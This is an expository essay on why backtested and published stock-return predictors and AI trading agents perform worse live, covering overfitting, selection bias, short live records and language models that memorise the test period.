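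Other evidence supports the trading explanation. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected shares, and short selling of shares with low predicted returns rose relative to that of shares with high ones. The returns of published portfolios also became more correlated with those of other published portfolios and less correlated with those of unpublished ones. Post-publication returns were lower for predictors concentrated in shares that are cheap to trade, where competition should work fastest. If the returns had only compensated investors for risk, publication should have made little difference.

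But the bound on luck holds only if $a_1$ is not negative, and it could be negative. Early adopters who buy the recommended shares push up their prices, so the portfolio does unusually well while money flows in. Publication may also select for good returns between the end of the sample and publication, because authors and referees often look at recent data and probably reject more of the predictors that collapsed straight after their samples. Either effect would delay some of the decline due to luck until after publication, when it would look like the result of informed trading.

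McLean and Pontiff also found no decline in the first 12 months after the original samples, although returns should fall immediately if luck was inflating them. The decline was 0.43 points in the fourth year after publication and 0.21 in the fifth. These swings are probably noise, so the split into 26% and 32% is less precise than it looks. In a 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, they estimated the two declines at 10% and 35%, and the first was not significantly different from zero.

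Trading became much cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns on every predictor, published or not. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing published and unpublished predictors in the same months, and the decline after publication was still 53%.

Averages over many predictors are also far more reliable than the later record of any one. A predictor with the average t-statistic in the study, 3.55 over 323 months, has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.68. If 58% of that disappears, its expected t-statistic over the 13 years after publication is only about 1.0, so most predictors that still work would fail a significance test. Even if nothing disappeared, it would be only about 2.5. The 97 portfolios have an average correlation of just 0.033 with one another, but that is enough to make their average only about as precise as an average of 23 independent portfolios.

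### Whether most published predictors are false

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that a new predictor should have a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of the usual 2, because researchers had tried so many variables. They also argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Of 1,000 worthless predictors, about 50 would pass the usual two-sided 5% test and about three would pass the stricter one.

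The higher hurdle is sensible for a new claim, but a predictor that misses it isn't necessarily false. A predictor with an expected t-statistic of 2.5 will miss the hurdle about 69% of the time. Chen (2021) uses 205 published predictors to argue the opposite view in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, and says that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates of the false discovery rate (the share of significant results that are due to luck) imply that most findings are true.

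Nobody knows how many variables researchers tried and abandoned. If 200 published predictors came from 4,000 attempts, luck alone could have produced all of them at the 5% significance level, but if they came from 800, it would have produced at most 40.

McLean and Pontiff's results limit how many of the published predictors could be false. A false predictor earns nothing on average after its original sample ends. If false and true predictors looked equally good in their original samples, and luck explains at most 26% of the original returns, then at most about 26% of the predictors can be false. That share would be lower if the true predictors had also been somewhat lucky. This argument has the same weaknesses as the 26% bound, but the bound would have to be far too low for most of the 97 predictors to be false.

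Researchers also dispute whether the original results can be reproduced. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 published anomalies, and 65% had t-statistics below 1.96. *Pockets of Replicability*, in the newsletter systematicallybiased, explains that very small companies caused much of the difference. They make up about 61% of American shares by number but only 3% by value, and many original studies gave every share equal weight. A pattern confined to such shares may be real, but a large fund couldn't earn much from it.

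Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2021), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found far more favourable results. They grouped the predictors into 13 themes, found that most could be replicated, and reported that they also worked in a new dataset covering 93 countries. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* puts their replication rate at 82%, compared with 35% in more pessimistic work.

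Part of the difference comes from their Bayesian method, which starts from the assumption that a typical predictor earns nothing and updates it with the data. In a simple version, the true t-statistics of all candidates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $s$, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of a predictor's true t-statistic is then

$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2} \times \text{measured } t.$$

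With $s = 2$, the estimate is 80% of the measured value. An honest researcher should therefore expect a fall of 20% after the original sample, and such a fall doesn't show that the finding was false. Related predictors also provide evidence about one another. If ten measures of cheapness were all profitable, an eleventh that was also profitable is more believable, which is why Jensen and colleagues argue that a large number of predictors can strengthen the evidence. This works only if the ten weren't themselves picked from a larger set of unreported tests.

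For a trader, replication is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a predictor has a t-statistic of 3.55 over 323 months and then earns nothing for the next 156, its t-statistic over the whole record is still about 2.9, so it "replicates" even though it stopped working 13 years ago. Testing in foreign markets avoids reusing the original data, but 93 countries provide far fewer than 93 independent tests, because their shares rise and fall together and global funds trade similar strategies in many of them. Pedersen, like Kelly, works at AQR, which runs funds based on such predictors.

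### Predictors that a computer mined

Published research doesn't show how many predictors were tried and failed. To get around this, Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer build about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and keep those with t-statistics above 2. The ratios had no theory behind them, and every failure was recorded. For each published predictor, they looked for mined ratios that had performed similarly over the same original sample, then compared how the published and mined predictors performed afterwards.

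The published and data-mined predictors both kept roughly half of their original returns out of sample. Published predictors with an explanation based on risk or economic equilibrium did no better than the rest. A plausible explanation seems to add little to the t-statistic in telling signal from overfitting, perhaps because researchers can find one for almost any result.

The comparison also complicates McLean and Pontiff's account of the decay. No journal had published the mined ratios, yet their returns fell by a similar amount after the same dates. Cheaper trading and better-equipped investors could explain both declines, with publication contributing less. However, many mined ratios resemble published ones, so investors who traded on a published predictor may also have reduced the returns on similar unpublished ones.

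Keeping half of the return is a surprisingly good result for data mining, since pure luck would have left none. Company accounts must contain many real patterns, or at least did until recently, and a mechanical search finds some of them. But the mined and published portfolios share one history, and the same styles of investing did well in much of it. *Real Time ML* similarly reports returns that are reduced but still worthwhile.

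### A good score with a disputed meaning

Researchers may agree on a model's walk-forward score but disagree about what the model learned. In 2024 Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou published *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, which argues that models of the market should have far more coefficients than observations. They took 15 monthly predictors, nearly all from Welch and Goyal's list, and expanded them into as many as 12,000 inputs. In one test, the model used all 12,000 inputs but trained on only the previous 12 months, so it had a thousand coefficients for every observation. A strategy that used the forecasts to time the market performed well in walk-forward tests from the 1920s onwards, and generally did better as the number of inputs grew. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou also proved that, under certain conditions, larger models should forecast better if the researcher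 shrinks their coefficients enough.

This contradicts the usual advice about overfitting, though Welch and Goyal's regression on all predictors shows why that advice exists. The results differ because an ordinary regression with too many inputs produces erratic forecasts, while heavy shrinkage keeps the coefficients small and spreads them over thousands of inputs.

Stefan Nagel looked at what such a model does with its 12 observations in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). Each input is a sine or cosine of a random combination of the 15 predictors. With thousands of them, the model depends only on how similar one month's predictors are to another's:

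$$k(x_t, x_s) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}c^2\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the set of predictors in month $t$, and $c$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. Under heavy shrinkage the forecast is proportional to a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

$$\hat r_{t+1} \propto \sum_{s} k(x_t, x_s)\, r_{s+1}$$

Most of the predictors, such as valuation ratios and interest rates, move slowly, so the most similar months in a 12-month window are usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy. It also takes smaller positions when the predictors are moving quickly. If similarity falls by 10% for each month further back, the 12 weights add up to 6.5. If the predictors' squared movements double, similarity falls by 19% a month and the weights add up to 3.9, so the same past returns lead to a position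 about 40% smaller.

Nagel concludes that the strategy succeeded because momentum with this kind of adjustment happened to work in past US returns, not because the model learned it from the training data. To check, he ran the method on artificial returns in which falls tended to follow rises. The model still bought after rises and performed poorly.

This experiment seems decisive about the 12-month version, because a model that learned from its data should have behaved differently when the pattern was reversed. It is less clear how far the criticism applies to complex models in general. Twelve returns contain too little information for almost any method to learn whether momentum or reversal prevails, so a much longer window would be a fairer test.

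Kelly and Malamud answered the critics in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), defending the theory and the broader case for large models. The theory doesn't depend on this one example, so Nagel could be right about the historical strategy while the theorem remains true. Weighting past returns by similarity is a legitimate way to forecast, but in a 12-month window the weights came mostly from the researcher's design rather than the data.

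The walk-forward test could not show whether the strategy's design benefited from hindsight. No future returns entered the training windows, and the joined record correctly describes what the strategy would have earned before costs. But a fixed momentum rule written down in advance would also have produced a good record. Researchers in the 2020s already knew that momentum had worked in many markets, so a design that builds it in can benefit from that knowledge even if nobody intended it. Confirming a modest Sharpe ratio on new returns would take decades.

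## Backtested strategies in live trading

A live record avoids the hindsight that can affect any historical test, because nobody can tune a strategy to prices that don't exist yet. Researchers have followed several large groups of strategies after their designers fixed the rules, and the later results were much worse than the backtests.

### Amateur algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on historical prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), by four Quantopian employees, studied 888 of these algorithms. The site had recorded when users deployed each algorithm, and the researchers ran the unchanged code on at least six months of prices from after that date. Users therefore couldn't have tuned their algorithms to those prices, but the profits were still simulated.

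The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted the Sharpe ratio afterwards, with an R² below 0.025 (a correlation of less than 0.16).

This sounds like proof of overfitting, but noise alone could produce a figure this low. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios vary between algorithms with a standard deviation of $s$, and that nobody overfits. With $y_b$ years of backtest and $y_l$ years of later data, the expected R² is about

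$$R^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2+1/y_b}\times\frac{s^2}{s^2+1/y_l}.$$

With five years of backtest, six months of later data and $s = 0.5$, this gives an R² of 6%. With $s = 0.3$, it gives 1.3%. Six months is so short that even knowing every true Sharpe ratio exactly would give an R² of only 11% with $s = 0.5$ and 4% with $s = 0.3$.

Algorithms that their authors had backtested more often showed a larger gap between backtest and later performance, which is the better evidence of overfitting. Picking the best of many trials should produce this pattern, but so could inexperience, if inexperienced authors both run more backtests and write worse algorithms.

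Volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were more useful predictors than the backtested Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many such features reached an R² of 0.17 on held-out data. A portfolio chosen using this model did significantly better than one made up of the algorithms with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios.

An R² of 0.17 is suspiciously high for such noisy data. If the later records are about six months long, either true Sharpe ratios vary by at least 0.64 or the model fitted conditions specific to the months in which the algorithms ran. The second explanation seems likely to be part of it, because the paper came out in March 2016 and many of the later records must have covered the same months. If hedged algorithms did well in those months because the market was weak, a model trained on some of the algorithms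 would predict the others well, even if it could not predict performance in the following year.

Thomas Wiecki advised Quantopian's users to hold out the most recent six months of data, test on them once at the end, and discard any idea that did badly. If "badly" means losing money, this rule discards 24% of strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and keeps half of the worthless ones.

### Strategies sold by banks

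Investment banks sell indices that follow fixed trading rules, such as holding currencies with high interest rates against those with low ones. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2017), Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies, taken from a database of about 3,000, with their results after launch. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. As Alpha Architect's summary of the study (2016) explains, a bank typically can't change the rules after launch, so both records describe the same strategy.

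Across the 215 strategies, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch, and the median fall was 73%. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, concludes that the industry's habit of halving backtested Sharpe ratios is too lenient.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, found a similar fall among 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, launched between 2009 and 2025. Liu compared the year before launch with the year after and scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10%. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to a drop in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. Commodity strategies fell most, from 6.5% to 2.1%, while interest-rate strategies barely changed. (Liu works for the asset manager that supplied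 the data.)

### Why the results fell

Overfitting could explain the whole fall in Sharpe ratio in Suhonen and colleagues' data. Suppose a bank tries many versions of a strategy, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, and sells the one with the best backtest over 10.7 years. With about 300 independent versions, the best backtest would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.20. A handful of settings can generate that many combinations, though most would resemble one another. The most complex strategies also lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, as we'd expect if extra rules make overfitting easier. But complex strategies may also fail more easily when markets change.

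Trading costs are a poor explanation for the gap. Quantopian simulated both periods, so real trading costs can't have caused it, and Liu's returns exclude transaction costs. After those costs, investors would have earned even less than Liu's 1.0%.

Crowding, in which too many investors make the same trades, is harder to rule out. Liu counted how many similar strategies launched in the same year, but the count didn't predict the average fall. It affected only how well the backtest predicted the next six months, and that effect was gone at twelve months. However, the number of launches is a weak substitute for the amount invested, which Liu couldn't observe. The later trades on Quantopian were simulated, so they couldn't have moved prices, although other people may have been trading on the same ideas.

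Changed market conditions matter more. Liu compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type, such as momentum or carry (earning the extra yield on higher-yielding assets). Measuring live returns this way removed most of the backtest's predictive value, so an impressive backtest mainly indicated that this type of strategy had recently done well. The average decline differed by over four percentage points a year between strategies launched after the worst conditions for their type and those launched after the best.

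The averages include other strategies' backtests, which could also be overfitted, but Liu got nearly the same results after repeating the analysis with only strategies that were already live. The comparison still doesn't show whether the market changed lastingly or the strategies shared the same luck, because a whole type of strategy can have a lucky year.

Suhonen and colleagues tried to rule out the 2008 financial crisis as an explanation by comparing only the three years before each strategy's launch with the three years after. The median fall was still 62%. This comparison can't avoid the crisis for all the strategies, although Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) says it does. LeCompte reports that 96 of them went live between 2005 and 2009, and the window includes part of the crisis for nearly all of those.

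Noise explains much of the difference in live performance between strategies, but not the fall in the median. If all 215 strategies had kept a true Sharpe ratio of 1.20, only about one would have had a negative live record over 4.6 years. If all had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would have. The actual number was 65. Most of the difference between those 65 and the profitable strategies may have been luck, which a buyer could easily mistake for a difference in quality.

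### What one year of returns can show

Investors often judge a strategy by its recent live performance. Over one year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0 has a 16% chance of a measured ratio above 1, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has the same chance of earning less than cash.

Suppose a fund runs 100 unrelated strategies, of which 20 have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and 80 are worthless. After a year, about ten of the real strategies and 13 of the worthless ones will have a measured ratio above 1. These 23 have an average measured ratio of 1.65 but an average true ratio of only 0.44. If the fund then invests only in these, their average measured ratio should fall by 73% the next year, the same percentage as in the bank study, even though no strategy has changed and nobody has overfitted a backtest.

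The fund might instead drop every strategy that loses money in a calendar year and keep the rest. On average, these are the strategies that remain:

| Years of live trading | Real strategies left | Worthless strategies left | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 17 | 40 | 30% |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 41% |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 54% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The rule works, but slowly, and it discards half the good strategies. It also wastes information, because it drops a strategy for a tiny loss in one year, however large its gains in the others. If the fund instead kept every strategy for four years and then required a Sharpe ratio of 0.77 over the whole period, it would again be left with five worthless strategies but would keep about 14 good ones instead of ten. However, it would have money in the worthless strategies for longer.

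More frequent reviews are worse. If the fund drops any strategy after a losing quarter, only about five of the 20 real strategies will survive the first year.

These figures also assume that chance affects each strategy independently. Strategies that make similar bets usually have bad years together, so when many do, the rule may drop nearly all the good ones at once. The AI agents that built models on futures data would have faced this problem in their practice year.

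### Hiring and firing managers

In 2008 Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal published a study of how 3,400 pension plans and other institutions hired and fired investment managers between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin. Once hired, those managers no longer beat their benchmarks on average.

Goyal and Wahal also looked at institutions that fired one manager and hired another. If the institutions had kept the managers they fired, their returns would have been no different.

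This result is stronger than noise alone would predict. In the example with 100 strategies, those with a measured ratio above 1 have an average true ratio of 0.44, while those that lost money average 0.07, so switching from the losers to the winners should help. That the institutions gained nothing suggests that skilled managers were rarer than one in five, or that their advantage shrank as new clients gave them more money to invest. Institutions also fire managers for reasons other than performance, which would weaken the pattern. Switching managers also costs money, so an institution that gains nothing before those costs ends up worse off.

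### Records that leave out the failures

A live record can have as much selection bias as a backtest. In a practice known as incubation, a fund company starts several small funds with its own money, waits a few years, and opens only the successful ones to the public. If a company incubates ten funds with independent returns and true Sharpe ratios of zero for three years, the best record will have an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.89. Although that fund earned its returns by trading at market prices, people who invest once it opens will probably earn nothing above the risk-free rate.

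Richard Evans measured the effect in *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010). Incubated funds beat other new funds by a risk-adjusted 3.5% a year and attracted more money when they opened to the public, but the outperformance then disappeared. Removing small funds from the data didn't correct the bias, but removing the earliest part of each fund's record did. So did starting each record when the fund received its ticker symbol, which usually happens around the time it opens to the public.

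A database that drops closed funds creates a similar bias. In the example with annual reviews, ten worthless strategies are left after three years. They have made money every year, with an average annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8. Anyone who sees only these survivors will find it hard to believe they are worthless.

Hedge-fund databases can add a further bias, because a fund may start reporting after a good run and include its earlier returns. Liu cites research finding that correcting for this removes much of the apparent persistence in hedge-fund performance. Liu's own data include strategies that did badly after launch but none that the banks tested and never sold, so the true gap between backtests and later performance is probably larger than the reported one.

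*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of AI systems that choose trades. Only 48 reported any control for the omission of failed companies or assets from their data, and only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

### Signals that fade before the evidence arrives

Waiting for a longer live record doesn't help if the signal disappears in the meantime. Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio starts at $S_0$ and declines at a steady rate $\lambda$, while its volatility stays the same. After $y$ years, the expected t-statistic of its live record is

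$$t(y) = \frac{S_0\left(1-e^{-\lambda y}\right)}{\lambda\sqrt{y}}.$$

At first the t-statistic rises, because the strategy is making money. Later it falls, because new years add noise but hardly any profit.

If the Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every two years, $\lambda$ is 0.35 and the expected t-statistic peaks at about 1.1 after 3.6 years, below the 1.645 that a one-sided 5% test requires. At the peak, the strategy has a 29% chance of passing the test, and its true Sharpe ratio has fallen to 0.28. The expected t-statistic would reach 1.645 only if the initial Sharpe ratio were above 1.5.

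A strategy may have stopped working even if its live record is statistically significant. If a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 for five years and no signal in the sixth, its expected ratio over all six years is still 0.83. Looking only at the latest year excludes the earlier profits, but a strategy with no signal will still make a profit by luck half the time.

Investors therefore have to choose between reacting quickly to fading signals, which means dropping many good strategies, and keeping failed strategies for years. An independent reason to expect a signal to fade, such as falling profits on similar trades elsewhere, would probably help more than a better rule for interpreting one strategy's returns.

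### Contests scored on future returns

Contests can collect live results from many people under the same rules. They also record the failures, provided that the organiser publishes every entry.

Short contests reward luck, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over one month has a standard error of about 3.5. The winner of Quantopian's first contest explained on the site's forum that he had searched the web for lists of shares that had performed well during the backtest period, and had tuned one setting to reduce the backtest's largest loss. His algorithm did very well in the one-month contest, then did badly as the market declined. The prize was the chance to run \$100,000 of Quantopian's money, and the account later dropped below \$90,000.

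Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied twelve contests on Quantiacs, a platform where entrants write code to trade futures. Everyone in a contest had the same data, and nobody could intervene after it began. In most of the contests, the interquartile range of entrants' Sharpe ratios was at least two, and the median was often negative. Unrelated strategies of equal quality would produce a spread of two by chance over about five and a half months, so it isn't evidence of large differences in skill.

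Guecioueur has better evidence of skill from people who entered more than once. A person's later entries tended to have higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than their earlier ones. Averaging over many people reduces the noise enough to detect this improvement, which could not be detected in any single person's record.

Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, runs a stock-forecasting contest. It gives entrants stock-market data with disguised features and hidden company names, and they submit predictions for thousands of shares. After about 20 trading days, Numerai scores each submission by comparing the predictions with what happened. Entrants can stake a cryptocurrency on their models, gaining if the score is positive and losing part of the stake if it is negative. Staking discourages people from entering models they don't believe in.

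Scoring forecasts across thousands of shares removes much of the noise from market movements and position sizes. Suppose a model's forecasts have an average correlation of 0.02 with later returns, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across 20-day periods. One year contains about 12.6 separate periods, so the expected t-statistic is about 2.4. Very few strategies have trading profits that reach that level in a year. New rounds start every trading day, but they add little information because their 20-day periods overlap. An entrant with many models can still cite the one that happened to do best.

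The M6 competition, organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, ran for a year from early 2022. Every four weeks, teams forecast how 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return, and chose a portfolio. Roughly a quarter of the 163 teams did better than a forecast that gave every asset an equal chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking. The most accurate team improved on that forecast by only about 2%. The organisers found a limited connection between the teams' forecasts and their investment decisions, so a good portfolio result was weak evidence of good forecasting.

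A year is also too short to identify the best investor among so many teams. If all 163 had no skill and their returns were independent, the highest Sharpe ratio among them would still be expected to be about 2.7.

### Live arenas for AI agents

Live arenas became popular for testing language models because a model's training data can't include prices that don't exist yet. This removes hindsight, but luck still affects the results, and the arenas have been short. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, which introduced a live arena for American shares (2026), nonetheless describes its format as a pure assessment of a model's ability to trade.

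*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed one simulated portfolio of shares in 15 large American companies and another of contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on events. All 21 made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3% and Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64.

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over 50 days is about 2.2, so even the best result was barely more than one standard error above zero. Differences between models are easier to measure than the ratios, because the portfolios could only buy the same 15 shares and so rose and fell together. But if their returns had a correlation of 0.92, luck alone would still produce a spread as wide as the one observed. In tests on replayed markets, Wang (2026, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*) found that two runs of the same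 model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of LiveTradeBench's 21 models on shares, although the test periods differed.

The models' results on shares and on Polymarket had almost no correlation. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues conclude that trading performance in one market doesn't carry over to another. They may be right, but the results are so noisy that the correlation would be close to zero even if skill did carry over.

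Yu and colleagues also ran a more informative test, recalculating each agent's returns as though it had held its positions from several days earlier. If the agents' decisions contain timely information, the delay should reduce their returns. The delay reduced returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns on shares. Yu and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that the agents don't act randomly, but the share results give little support for this.

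Agent Market Arena tested four trading-agent designs, each with five language models, on two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla. Holding Tesla gave a lower ratio, 6.00, but a higher return, 46.9% against the agent's 40.8%. Over two months, the best of 20 agents with no skill and unrelated returns would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.7.

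Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design matters more than its language model. One design, which imitates a hedge fund team, had identical results to two decimal places with all five models, losing 29.15% on Tesla and gaining 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Changing the model clearly made no difference to that agent, but the gap between it and the other designs depends heavily on a few positions held during one two-month period.

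Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. Bencsik and colleagues cite an estimate that ten agents built on the same language model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Many arenas also use simulated money, which makes trading easier. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models \$10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a regulated market for bets on events, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The exchange frequently rejected the models' orders because nobody would trade at the prices they wanted. Four newer models traded with simulated money and had every order filled, so their results weren't comparable with those of the first six.

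### A larger record of AI trading

The longest of these records comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers two groups of agents between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. In the second, more than 500 agents traded mostly cryptocurrency futures for 69 days, using simulated money at live prices. The record spans six months but contains only about 90 days of trading, in two markets.

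In the first group, where each trade cost 2.3% in fees, only 16% of accounts made a profit and the median account lost about half its value. In the second group, agents lost \$217,000 in total between June and late July. They would have lost \$148,000 without fees, so fees made up about a third of the loss. The simulation did not include slippage (getting a worse price than expected), so real results would have been worse.

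Agents that did well in one period did no better than others in the next. The rank correlation between consecutive periods was 0.018, with a p-value of 0.93. Those figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so this test could easily have missed moderate skill. A second test gave a correlation of 0.07 with a p-value of 0.118, which implies a much smaller standard error. Together, the two tests make it unlikely that past returns strongly predicted future ones, but they don't rule out a weak relationship.

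The agents' results also depended heavily on one another. In the first group, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. In the second group, the 6,400 positions contained about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so treating every position as independent made the error margins about 2.5 times too narrow.

Barton and colleagues withdrew three of their earlier findings, and their account of the mistakes is probably the most useful part of the paper. As new data arrived, one p-value rose from 0.0067 to 0.19, then fell to 0.0277. Someone who stopped at the first figure would have announced a discovery. Live records generally carry this risk because investors check them constantly. If an investor tests a worthless strategy every six months for five years, using a two-sided 5% test on all the data so far, the chance of at least one significant result is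 about 19%.

Barton and colleagues also measured luck by running agents with identical instructions, which ended up about \$3,500 apart. In another comparison, they took pairs of identical agents and shifted one agent's trading schedule by 15 minutes. In one pair, one agent lost \$88 while the other made \$21, and two other pairs differed by \$55 and \$84. They note that most of the effects people try to measure in such contests are smaller than this variation.

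## Language models that know the test period

A language model can do well in a backtest because its training data cover the test period. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, including news and market commentary. This text is supposed to contain nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. If an analyst tests a model with a 2025 cutoff on 2022 markets, the model's training data probably included articles explaining which shares rose that year and why.

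Splitting the data by date doesn't solve this problem. The model's forecast on day $t$ is

$$\hat r_{t+1} = f(x_t;\ \theta_C).$$

Here $x_t$ is what the analyst gives the model, such as prices and headlines up to day $t$. The model's weights, $\theta_C$, are the numbers it learned from text up to the cutoff $C$. The analyst can keep anything later than day $t$ out of $x_t$, but if $C$ is later than $t$, the weights may already contain information about the return being predicted. An ordinary walk-forward test avoids this by refitting the model at each step on earlier data only, which is too expensive for a large language model. Purging doesn't help either, because it deletes rows from a training set, and the analyst can't delete a month of news from trained weights.

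### What models recall

Wang tested recall of past returns directly in the study that introduced rta-bench-1, a benchmark in which AI agents trade 56 large American shares in replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how named shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, about ten times the level that would be respectable for a forecast of monthly market returns. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so those guesses may have been no better than chance.

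Other models had memorized less. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

A model that remembers the test period doesn't necessarily trade more profitably in it. Wang ran Luna as a trading agent with real names and dates, and again with disguised ones. Averaging Wang's results for individual runs gives a return of 14.4% in 2020 with real names and 0.9% without them. In 2022, when the market fell, Luna lost 9.7% with real names and 3.7% without them. The 2020 difference looks like an effect of memory, but if Luna had used its memory of 2022, it would have held fewer shares that year. It held more shares in both years when it saw the names, which helped in the rising market and hurt in the falling one.

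Memory may matter more for narrower questions. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents on 598 earnings announcements by the same 56 companies. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the relevant dates, Luna correctly predicted the direction of the share's reaction for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. If about 400 of the announcements came before the cutoff, the first figure is clearly better than guessing, but the two figures differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. An agent based on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per announcement before its cutoff when given the company's name, and lost 25.5 afterwards. The gain was the largest in the study, so luck probably contributed.

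### Results before and after the cutoff

A model that profits from memory should do worse when the test period falls after its training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (2025), named for this effect, introduced a benchmark for measuring such leakage in trading agents. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), *Profit Mirage* showed that most published agents failed to beat simple baselines after their cutoffs.

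Benhenda ran a similar comparison with five large technology shares over two half-years. Buying and holding the shares returned about 25% in each. The table shows how many percentage points each model or rule earned above that:

| Model or rule | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
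| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, with a 2020 cutoff | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The three ordinary models all did much worse in the second period, while Pitinf-Large, a commercial model whose training data end before both periods, did about equally well in both. This would be expected if the ordinary models had memorised information about the first period. However, the results in the last two rows, where memorisation is impossible, also changed by about ten points, in opposite directions. The test covers only five similar shares and one half-year on each side of the cutoff, so much of the fall could come from differences in market conditions between the two periods.

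Training data may have covered part of the second period too. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated financial facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, and their figures imply that DeepSeek's knowledge extended into the third quarter of 2024.

### Headlines traded before publication

Wang's first study also measured a leak in the data that can affect any strategy that trades on news. If a company reports its earnings at 16:05 in New York, the headline has the same date as that day's closing price, set at 16:00. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date will buy at a price from five minutes before the news.

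Wang tested how the timing of headlines and trades changes the returns of a simple rule. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline says the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and shorts it after a miss or a cut. On 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines by calendar date and traded from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang replayed each headline at its publication time and traded from the next open.

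The whole apparent profit came from the 178 headlines published after the close. With calendar dates, the rule earned an average of 103.0 basis points on these, which implies that it lost an average of about 15.5 basis points on the other 266 trades.

Reading the evening's news gives a trading agent little advantage if the backtest fills its orders at a price set after the news came out. In another experiment, Wang let agents read headlines published in the evening, after the close, but filled their orders at the next open. The agents' returns didn't improve, because the opening price already reflected the news.

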